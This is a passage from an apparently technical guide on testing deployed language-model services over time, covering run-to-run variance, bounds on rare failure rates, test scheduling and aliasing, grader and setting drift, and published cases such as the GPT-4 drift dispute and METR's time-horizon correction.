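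$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Tk}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between prompts, which differ in difficulty, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs of the same prompt. Repeats reduce only the second term. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured both for an agent built on Sonnet, running each of 87 tasks five times. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so $\rho$ was 0.78. The 435 runs therefore estimated the agent's average performance on tasks of this kind about as precisely as single runs of 105 different tasks would have. If 435 different tasks could have been found, running each once would have halved the standard error.

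The choice reverses when the question is whether the system has changed on a fixed test set. The same prompts appear on both sides of the comparison, so their differences in difficulty largely cancel, leaving the variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation for coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three open-weight models in two agent programs, each at two settings of randomness, ten times over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. Although nothing changed between runs, each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

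Setting the randomness to zero did not make runs identical, because servers still round and batch their calculations differently from run to run. In one pair of runs at zero, the model's text was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run wrote "Let me search" and the other wrote "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

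Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 full runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. On 500 tasks, that is 4,500 and 18,000 attempts per agent. The models were weaker than today's best, and the standard deviation may differ for other agents, so a tester should measure it before using these numbers.

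Repeated runs also reveal intermittent failures that a stable average hides. The coding-agent benchmark *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times, and its quality index had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100. Yet of the 32 test points, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sonnet similarly passed 24 of the 87 tasks at least once but only 12 in all five runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts the tasks that enter or leave the group an agent solves consistently, so that gains on some tasks don't cancel out losses on others.

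Newer models still give inconsistent results from run to run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from three providers, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. They scored consistency on a task as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. One of the benchmarks, a simulated customer-service desk, had only 26 usable tasks, so small differences between models on it mean little.

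Five runs are enough to show that an agent is inconsistent but far too few to show that it is reliable. If all five runs of a task succeed, the failure rate on that task could still be as high as 45% under the zero-failure bound.

The number of repeats a tester needs depends on how rare the failure is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) finds that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and that three answers were enough to reach 95% agreement. But a majority verdict can miss a rare failure, since a prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 20 attempts still counts as safe. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports diminishing returns after 20 to 50 samples per prompt. However, 50 samples have only about a 5% chance of showing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts.

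To estimate the support assistant's overall failure rate, the company should spread its tests over many different customer questions. To look for misrouting, it can send one question hundreds of times over new connections. The difficulty is then constant, so any change in the answers comes from chance or from the system. The company should choose a question that the wrong servers are likely to answer incorrectly, but it may not know how to choose one until it has seen the fault.

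### The limit on proving very low failure rates

Engineers of safety-critical software met the arithmetic of rare failures decades ago. Aviation rules ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester could conclude from a program that had run for $t_0$ hours without failing. Starting from no prior knowledge of the failure rate, they found that the probability of surviving a further $t$ hours is

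$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000, and a tester who wants the same odds for a billion hours must first observe a billion hours without failure. Butler and Finelli reach a similar result with classical statistics. If a system has a $10^{-9}$ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for a single failure is over a million years on one test machine and 114 years on 10,000 machines.

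Language models are easier to test in one respect, because testers can run many short requests in parallel. To bound the failure rate at one in a million, the company needs about 3 million answers without a failure, which is a month of its traffic. A bound of one in a billion would take 82 years of traffic, but grading errors become a problem long before that. If the grader wrongly marks one good answer in 10,000 as a failure, 3 million good answers will produce about 300 apparent failures that someone has to check.

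The system also has to stay the same throughout testing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long period without failure can restore confidence. Every change to an AI system's model, prompt or router raises the same problem, and a deployed system rarely goes a month without such a change.

A developer's good record is not enough to fill the gap. If all we know about a developer is that its last $n$ releases met the required standard, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will meet it at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five successes that is 6/7, and the remaining one in seven chance of falling short is far too high where the requirement is one in a billion. They conclude that extreme confidence after a feasible test has to come mostly from strong beliefs held before it, and that those beliefs need their own scientific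 basis. They advise designing the software's surroundings so that nobody depends on it being nearly perfect. Under British guidance for nuclear plants, for instance, safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

### Extrapolating from the tail

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a way to get more information from each test. A clean answer normally counts only as a success, but two prompts that have both produced clean answers may have very different chances of producing a harmful one, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and they forecast the highest one among many more prompts than they tested.

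The method has four steps:

1. For each of $m$ test prompts, measure the elicitation probability $p$. The tester can compute it from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular harmful text, or sample many answers and count.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
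4. For a deployment with $n$ prompts, set $S = 1/n$, read the corresponding score off the line and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values of many distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, which gives a straight line far enough out in the tail.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of the probability of one specific harmful text were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted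 a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment, which sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for telltale words, the average error was a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten).

This does not refute Littlewood and Strigini, because the extra reach comes partly from richer measurements and partly from the assumed shape of the tail, which is the kind of prior belief they said a tester would need. Jones and colleagues found some evidence for that assumption over the range they checked, which was at most a thousandfold increase in prompts. It is untested beyond that range, and they did not study what happens when users start sending prompts that differ from those in the test.

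The shape is also hard to check from the data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) tried to estimate it from 2,000 prompts, treating the top 5% (100 values) as the tail. The estimate moved from 0.69 to 0.97 between conditions. The fit passed a standard goodness-of-fit test in every condition, but the protocol rejected them all because it requires at least 500 tail values. Jones and colleagues avoid this error by fixing the shape in advance, but they acknowledge that a line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts were in the test.

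Testers with access to a model's internals can estimate the probability of a rare failure with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. It samples from that version and weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, this can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful answer. Customers who reach a model only through an endpoint cannot alter its activations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) works without internal access and estimates how often prompts from a reference set make a model consume extreme amounts of resources.

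These methods look for rare behaviour in the model the tester measured. In fault (a), the rare event is a request reaching the wrong server. If all the measurements come from healthy servers, the fitted tail describes only those servers, and extrapolating from it will not reveal the misrouting.

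## When to repeat a test and what falls between two tests

A test can only find a fault that is present while the test runs. Suppose a fault lasts $L$ days and the company tests every $T$ days, with $L$ shorter than $T$. The next test falls within the fault only if the fault begins less than $L$ days before it. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two tests, the probability of that is $L/T$. The test must then also raise an alarm. With power $w$, the chance of detection is

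$$P(\text{detection}) = \frac{L}{T} \times w$$

For faults longer than the interval, let $k$ be the number of whole intervals that fit into $L$ and $f$ the fraction of an interval left over. At least $k$ tests fall within the fault, a further one does so with probability $f$, and the formula becomes

$$P(\text{detection}) = 1-(1-w)^k\,(1-fw)$$

The system-prompt fault in Claude Code lasted four days in mid-April, so a tester who ran an evaluation on the first of every month would have missed it. The table gives the chances of catching a four-day fault that raises the support assistant's failure rate from 2% to 3%. The third column uses the earlier rule, an alarm at 30 failures in 1,000 questions, which has a power of 53%. In the last column, the total stays at 30,000 questions a month, which the company can use in one large test or spread over many small ones.

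| Interval | Chance that a test falls within the fault | Chance of an alarm with 1,000 questions per test | Chance of an alarm with 30,000 questions a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 13% | 7% | 13% |
| 7 days | 57% | 30% | 57% |
| 1 day | 100% (four tests) | 95% | 95% |

The company is more likely to catch short faults if it spreads its questions over more tests. It can still detect lasting changes almost as well, because it can add up the daily results at the end of the month. But more tests also produce more false alarms, about seven a year for daily testing at 2% per test. Raising the threshold to 34 failures reduces that to about one a year. It also lowers the chance of catching the four-day fault from 95% to about 68%, which is still higher than with one large test a week.

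Frequent testing doesn't make up for very low power in each test. If the misrouting in fault (a) lasted 30 days, four weekly tests would certainly run during it. Each would have only about 3% power, so the chance of at least one alarm would be 11%, compared with 8% if nothing were wrong.

If a change persists, the interval between tests affects only how long the change takes to detect. The average delay is $T(1/w - 1/2)$, where $T$ is the interval and $w$ is the probability that a single test detects the change. With tests of 1,000 questions, a lasting rise to 3% takes on average about six weeks to detect if the tests are monthly, ten days if they are weekly and a day and a half if they are daily.

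### Faults that come back

Engineers who test computer chips have long dealt with faults that appear, vanish and return. Su, Koren and Malaiya (1978), in *A Continuous-Parameter Markov Model and Detection Procedures for Intermittent Faults*, modelled a system with such a fault as moving at random between a working state and a faulty one. Their model runs in continuous time, which they considered more realistic than the discrete steps of earlier models. The system leaves the working state at rate $\lambda$ and the faulty state at rate $\mu$, so a working period lasts $1/\lambda$ on average and a faulty period lasts $1/\mu$.

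Kranitis, Merentitis and colleagues, in *Optimal Periodic Testing of Intermittent Faults In Embedded Pipelined Processor Applications*, use this model to choose a test schedule. If the system is working at one test, the probability that it is faulty at the next test, a time $T$ later, is

$$P_{01}(T) = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\left(1-e^{-(\lambda+\mu)T}\right)$$

When $T$ is several times longer than a typical episode, the exponential term is close to zero. Each test then finds the fault with probability $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$, the share of time the fault is active. If the test never misses an active fault and the system starts healthy, the tester needs $1/P_{01}(T)$ tests on average to find the fault.

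If a fault in the support assistant lasts four days on average and returns after an average of 56 healthy days, it is active one-fifteenth of the time.

| Interval | Chance of catching any one episode | Average number of tests until the first detection | Average wait until the first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 13% | 15 | 450 days |
| 7 days | 47% | 18 | 124 days |
| 1 day | 88% | 64 | 64 days |

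Weekly and daily tests are less likely to catch the fault than they would be if it always lasted exactly four days, because episode lengths vary in the model and most episodes are shorter than the average. Monthly testing eventually finds the recurring fault, but by then the fault has occurred seven or eight times. A fault that happens only once and falls between two tests is never detected.

The best interval also depends on how long a test takes. For a processor that interrupts its work to check itself, Kranitis and colleagues add the time spent on tests that find nothing to the time lost when a fault spoils a job, then find the interval that minimizes the total. In their example, a job takes 1,000 milliseconds, a self-test takes 0.3 milliseconds and healthy stretches average 100 milliseconds. The best interval is 7.64 milliseconds for a permanent fault, 5.38 for faults that average 100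 milliseconds and 2.24 for faults that average 10. Faults one-tenth as long therefore call for tests about 2.4 times as often, though the exact ratio depends on the times used in the example.

The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* addresses the same problem with two possible aims, minimizing the expected cost up to detection or maximizing the probability of catching the first fault. The second aim suits a company whose assistant could do serious harm in a single episode.

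The model fits AI services only roughly. It assumes constant rates, but faults in a deployed system tend to begin with an update and end when an engineer fixes something. It also assumes that a test always detects an active fault. A company that estimates $\mu$ from its own test record will probably overestimate how long episodes last, because long episodes are more likely to coincide with a test and be recorded.

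### Cycles that a regular test hides

Suppose the support assistant fails on 1.5% of requests at its best hour of the day and 2.5% at its worst. Nightly tests at the best hour would give a stable result of 1.5% month after month, but would understate the failure rate for most of the day.

A regular test can also turn a cycle into a false trend, an effect known as aliasing. If the test takes half an hour and the program starts each run 24 hours after the last one ended, the runs are 24.5 hours apart. Each starts half an hour later in the day than the one before, and after 48 runs, or 49 days, the test has gone once round the clock. If the series begins at the worst hour, the measured failure rate falls from 2.5% to 1.5% over about three and a half weeks and then climbs back. A team that looked at the first three weeks could easily credit its latest prompt change with the improvement. In general,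 a cycle of period $P$ sampled at a nearby interval $T$ appears as a cycle of period

$$P_{\text{apparent}} = \frac{1}{\left|\,1/P-1/T\,\right|}$$

To measure a cycle's length correctly, the tester has to sample more than twice per cycle. Tests every three hours can therefore identify cycles longer than six hours. A four-hour cycle in the same data would look like a twelve-hour one.

The company can avoid most of this by spreading each day's 1,000 questions over all 24 hours. The daily average then covers the whole cycle, and the company can also compare results hour by hour. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend collecting data at evenly spaced times over one or more full weeks, at least daily and ideally hourly, with several repeats each time.

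### Whether the published fluctuations exceed chance

Their own study is the most direct attempt to find a daily rhythm in a language model. GPT-4o answered a multiple-choice question about batteries and light bulbs from the German Physics Olympiad. Only one of the four statements was true, and each correct decision to select or leave out a statement earned a quarter point. They chose a question that the model got neither almost always right nor almost always wrong, so that changes in either direction would be visible. However, single answers to such a question also vary a great deal.

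Random draws alone would explain nearly all of the variation in the study's series. The reported standard deviation of single answers was 0.260, so the average of ten independent answers should have a variance of $0.260^2/10 = 0.0068$ even if the model never changes. The actual series had a variance of about 0.0069, calculated from the strength of the study's six rhythms and their 20.3% share of the total. If real rhythms made up a fifth of the variance, the series should have had a variance of about 0.0082. With 702 points in the series, chance would not normally produce a gap that large, though a smaller rhythm could still be there.

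The significance test has a related weakness. Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the series 1,000 times to see how strong each frequency would be if the order of the results carried no information. They counted a frequency as significant if its strength exceeded 95% of the shuffled values. They tested about 87 frequencies separately, so about four should pass by chance, and six passed. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass in about 27% of series with no rhythm. The 20% figure is the combined strength of frequencies selected for being strong, so it would be well above zero even in pure noise. The swing of 0.14 is the widest range that the six combined waves reach over a long period, not the difference between a typical morning and evening.

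The rhythms also do not match a simple daily cycle. Tschisgale and Wulff predicted a peak at 24 hours, and further peaks near 21 and 28 hours if the daily rhythm varied over the week. They found peaks at 21.0 and 30.9 hours but none at 24, even though each of the eight times of day had about 870 answers, enough to estimate its average to within about 0.02. They attribute the difference between 28 and 30.9 hours mainly to the limited resolution of the analysis, and interpret the missing 24-hour peak as a sign that the daily rhythm changes over the week.

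The study is therefore weak evidence of a rhythm even for this one question, and it cannot support a claim about language models in general. A new series could test only the six frequencies already named, which would avoid the problem of searching through 87. Tschisgale and Wulff also suggest running the same test on a locally hosted model, where other people's traffic cannot affect the answers. If server load causes the rhythm, it should weaken or disappear there.

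The study's explanation is compatible with Anthropic's statement in September 2025 that it never reduces quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load". The study tested an OpenAI model, and a company can also give worse answers at busy times without meaning to. In an earlier notice, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that it never "intentionally" degrades quality in response to demand, which does not rule out accidents. Two of the three infrastructure faults that Anthropic described in its September post show how accidental faults can vary with the time of day. The share of misrouted requests changed from hour to hour, and the compiler fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, which depend on traffic.

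The same question about noise applies to *GardenBench*, a set of just over 100 short tasks, such as naming a bird in a photograph, decoding a word or counting the clothes in a wardrobe. A program runs the tasks at 2 a.m. Eastern time and accepts only exact matches with the reference answers. Its developers analysed 16 models over 15 days in August 2026 and concluded that performance "varies meaningfully day to day", but they found no steady rise or fall in any model's performance.

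They did not compare the fluctuations with what chance would produce. The largest swings came from two DeepSeek models that cannot read images and so took only the 35 text tasks. Chance should also produce the largest swings in these models' scores. The score appears to be an average over groups of tasks, and the text models have four groups, one of which contains five questions. One different answer in that group would move the whole score by 5 percentage points.

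The changes in ranking are weak evidence too. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, and they swapped places between 17, 23 and 26 August. If chance alone gives each daily score a standard deviation of 2 points, a model that is truly 1 point worse will score higher on about 36% of days. The fall in GPT-5.6 Sol's score on 27 July also looks less striking because it came the day after the model's highest score in the trial run, and a record high is usually followed by a lower score even if nothing has changed.

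The developers could measure the noise by running the whole benchmark twice, an hour apart, on some days. The system has little time to change in an hour, so the two scores should differ mainly because of noise. Only larger differences between days need another explanation. A full run costs about $50, so the check is affordable. The benchmark was designed to run daily, but the strongest models were tested least often to save money, with GPT-5.5 running weekly and GPT-5.6 Sol "bi-weekly".

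An older series shows a change well above the noise. In *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) sent 1,000 questions to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo three times each every day from 5 March 2023, and analysed 207 days of answers. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One measure was the share of an answer's words that also appear in a human reference answer.

| Period in 2023 | Average word overlap | Standard deviation between days |
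|---|---|---|
| 5 to 23 March | 0.2816 | 0.0035 |
| 24 March to 9 May | 0.2965 | 0.0020 |
| 10 May to 27 June | 0.2960 | 0.0019 |
| 28 June to 14 August | 0.2457 | 0.0015 |
| 15 August to 2 October | 0.2457 | 0.0016 |

The drop on 28 June was more than 25 times the usual day-to-day variation, and the score then stayed at its new level for three months, which sampling noise cannot explain. The name gpt-3.5-turbo always referred to the newest version, so updates were expected, and Tu and colleagues connect both steps with new versions. Word overlap is a poor measure of quality, since a correct answer can use different words, but it was precise enough here to show that the model's behaviour had changed and on which day.

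Tu and colleagues also ran a monthly series of 38,730 questions on tasks such as reading comprehension and arithmetic. On one reading test, the score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April and then held steady for two months. The drop was easy to detect with monthly tests because it lasted, but it could be dated only to the weeks between the March and April runs.

### Fixed, random and triggered schedules

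A fixed schedule is easy to run and sets a maximum gap between tests. Random timing reduces aliasing but also reduces coverage. If the company tests once a week on average but at completely random moments, some gaps will be long, and the chance that a test falls within a four-day fault drops from 57% on a fixed weekly schedule to 44%. Choosing one random moment within each calendar week raises it to 54%, although two tests can then be almost a fortnight apart.

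Random timing matters most when the tested party knows the schedule and gains from a good result. A vendor that saves money with a weaker model could switch back to the better one an hour before each test, and $L/T$ would no longer apply because the vendor would be timing the degraded periods to miss the tests. If the vendor cannot predict the tests and uses the weaker model 10% of the time, 22 random tests have a 90% chance of including at least one degraded period. Random timing works only if the vendor also cannot recognise the test traffic. If the same 1,000 questions arrive from the same account every time, the vendor can answer them with the better model whenever they arrive.

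A known test schedule can cause harm even when no one intends it. If a supplier releases updates on Tuesdays and the company tests on Mondays, customers use each update for six days before the company tests it. Moving the test to Wednesday reduces that to one day.

A change-triggered schedule runs a test whenever the system changes, which can cut the delay to hours. But it depends on someone knowing about the change and thinking it matters. Anthropic's engineers regarded the load-balancing change of 29 August 2025 as routine, so it would probably not have triggered a quality test. An outside customer won't know to run a test after a silent update, and a slow rise like fault (b) doesn't trigger one because it has no single starting event.

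A test that begins after a change is announced also has no earlier results for comparison. When OpenAI announced its changes to GPT-5.6 Sol, *GardenBench* already had results from the previous days, whereas a tester who started that day could measure only the altered model. The support company therefore needs both a small daily test, with its questions spread at random over the 24 hours, and a larger test before and after each change it makes itself.

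### What a series of tests cannot recover

If a fault begins and ends between two tests, the test results will not show it. Adding questions to the next test or using better statistics afterwards will not help. To find the fault, the company would need records of live use from the period between the tests, if it kept any.

The start of a lasting change is uncertain by at least the interval between two tests. A weak test adds to this uncertainty because it can come back clean after the change has begun. At a power of 53%, the first test after a rise to 3% misses it 47% of the time. An engineer who searches only the updates made since the last clean test will then often search the wrong week's updates.

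An alarm also raises questions that the original test was not designed to answer. If refund answers have got worse, the company will want to put many more refund questions to the old version, which is impossible if the provider has withdrawn it and nobody kept a copy. Facchini had this problem after a year, when two of the models from the first audit had been retired. Stored answers make up for part of the loss. Tu and colleagues kept the full text of ChatGPT's responses and could later extract 265 features from them, including many that a plain score would not have recorded. But stored answers cover only the questions asked at the time. If the company also failed to log which model, prompt and settings produced them, it may be able to show that the answers changed, but not which version gave the better ones or how to restore it.

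## Keeping the test, the grader and the settings comparable over time

A difference between two test scores measures a change in the system only if the rest of the measurement stayed the same. If the support company switches to new questions, a new grader or new settings, the score can move when nothing has changed for customers, or stay flat while the system gets worse.

### Scores that move while the system stays the same

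The simplest cause is a revised test set. If the revision increases the share of refund questions from 20% to 40%, the support assistant's measured failure rate rises from 2% to 3%, just as its live rate did after the product recall.

A new grader can have the same effect. If it rejects one in a hundred of the good answers that the old grader accepted, the measured failure rate again rises from 2% to about 3%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that newer graders are not consistently stricter, though people often assume they are. The study had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals, and Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Newer graders are not reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared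 Qwen3 graders of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax. The only robust gain between neighbouring versions was from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

The prompt template, the fixed wording around each question, can also affect scores. When Zhang and Yang reworded the scoring instructions without changing their meaning, the scores from one grader, Mistral-Small 3.2, became more spread out, with the standard deviation rising from 0.31 to 0.53. The same rewording made no difference to its predecessor.

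Sampling settings control how the model picks each token. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Leaving a setting blank is risky because the provider chooses the default and can change it, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's reasoning effort in March 2026. If the live assistant specifies its own effort level and the test program does not, a new default affects only the test.

Answers can still differ at a temperature of zero, at which the model always picks the most probable token, as they did for Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents. The reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters:

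$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces most of the variation to batch size. The server splits each calculation in whatever way is fast for the current batch, so other users' requests change the order in which numbers are added, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

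A large Qwen3 model, asked 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A grader that checks facts would accept both, but a program that compares texts word for word would report a change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also lists the number and type of chips among the causes of such differences, so a company that moves its model to new hardware can expect some answers to change.

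There is no obvious reason why one order of addition should give better answers than another, so rounding should mostly add noise to a score. The compiler fault at Anthropic, by contrast, made answers worse.

### Scores that stay flat while the system gets worse

Test questions can leak into a model's training data, for example when someone publishes them or a provider trains on customers' requests. Suppose the assistant's real failure rate rises from 2% to 3% after a model update, but the new model has memorised a third of the test questions and never fails on them. The measured failure rate is then $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 3\% = 2\%$, the same as before the update.

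A system can be tuned to the test even if the questions never leak. Suppose the company's engineers try 20 versions of the system prompt on the same 1,000 questions and keep the one with the fewest failures. If all 20 have a true failure rate of 2% and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, the chosen version will show a failure rate of about 1.3%, but customers will still get 2%. If the engineers repeat this after every update, the lucky scores can hide a real decline.

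The grader can also fail to distinguish good work from bad. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of Zhang and Yang's 300 proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each one. The average score from such a grader would barely change even if the proposals became much worse.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to decide whether a number such as 17077 is prime. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 such questions fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took GPT-4's fall as proof that it had got worse.

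Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In most cases, neither version checked the possible factors. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the original paper gave no evidence that it had become less capable.

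Chen and colleagues then revised the paper and tested 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The middle row of the table can be calculated by assuming that GPT-4 did as well on the primes as it did in the first version.

| Numbers tested | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites (calculated) | about 70% | nearly 100% |
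| All 1,000 (revised version) | 84.0% | 51.1% |

A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on the balanced test, so the June result fits the objection well. The March result fits less well, because a model that nearly always said "prime" could not have reached 84%. The choice of composites may explain this, since Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with factors below 30, while the revised test included some that are easier to recognize as composite. One was 4323, which is divisible by 3, though GPT-4 got it wrong.

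The second dispute was about code. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy programming problems to an online judge, and the share it accepted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had wrapped its code in formatting marks, which made the submissions invalid. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test penalized formatting meant to be helpful. In the revision, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text before submission, and the share rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. That is 26 correct solutions against 35, a difference that could be due to chance.

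Both ways of scoring are legitimate, but they measure different things. A programmer who reads the answer can ignore the formatting marks, but a company whose software runs the answer directly would have had a working product in March and a broken one in June. Which version scores higher can also depend on the prompt. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count "happy numbers", which are defined by a property of their digits. Between March and June, accuracy rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without an instruction to reason step by step, but fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with one.

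The study still supports the claim that identical prompts got very different answers from the two versions. On a survey of opinions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, whereas running the same version twice changed only 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June), so chance was not the main cause. On a medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed while its accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so average accuracy did not reflect much of the change. Because the study compared two versions that OpenAI offered under separate names, it is not evidence of a silent update or of gradual drift within one version.

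### METR's correction of March 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes each model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of a task, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

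METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting program had included a penalty on large values of $\beta$, which made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed on most of METR's tasks, and few tasks are long enough to show where their success rate drops to 50%. A flatter curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty exaggerated these models' horizons. METR effectively removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less.

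No model had changed, but anyone who compared an uncorrected value with a later, corrected one could have missed real progress. If the correction cuts an old model's horizon from 10 hours to 8 and a new model's horizon is then measured at 10 hours, the new model's horizon is 25% longer, although the two published numbers are the same.

METR had kept the individual results, so it could make the correction by recalculating the curves without running any model again. Readers can also use the 3 March entry in the update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to work out which published values came before the correction.

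Other reasonable choices of curve would have reduced recent horizons by up to 35%. In one check, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and the model's estimated horizon counterintuitively fell from 12 hours to 9. Better results on short tasks made the curve steeper, so it reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

### Recording every setting

The first remedy is to save, for every run, the model identifier that the server returns, the full prompt, the sampling settings, the time of each request, and the versions of the test set, grader and analysis code. The company should also save every answer in full. This takes some storage and a little programming, and the other remedies depend on it.

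It does not cover what the provider keeps hidden, such as the batch size or the type of chip. Companies that run their own models can remove the effect of batch size by using a method that fixes the order of addition. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 of its model's answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, however, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with this method instead of 26, and 55 seconds with an earlier version. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones also removes most of the variation, but the numbers take up twice as much memory.

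### A fixed test set beside a refreshed one

A fixed test set keeps results comparable over time, but the system may become good at only those questions. To check for this, the company could also test it on a fresh sample of recent customer requests. If the failure rate is 2% on the fixed set and 3% on the fresh one, leakage or tuning is one possible cause of the difference.

The main drawback is the labour. To detect that gap with 80% power, the company needs about 3,800 questions in each set. At five minutes per reference answer, each refresh takes over 300 hours of work.

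A lower score on new questions does not prove that the old ones leaked, because the new ones may be harder. When METR excluded the 15% of its tasks that are public, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from just under 12 hours to just over 7, while most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of tasks of a type the model is generally good at, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

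Keeping test questions private does not prevent tuning either. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models of 2025 scored, and that the topics of all the tasks are public. A developer who trains a model on similar topics could raise its score without meaning to. Questions are also hard to keep private when a provider receives them with every test. For its private tasks, METR uses only those hosts of open models that agree not to retain the data.

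### Running the old and new tests together

When a test has to change, the company should run both versions on the same systems for a while. METR did this in January 2026, when it expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and switched testing software. The table gives some results from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which predate the March correction.

| Model | Horizon on the old test (minutes) | Horizon on the new test (minutes) | Change |
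|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
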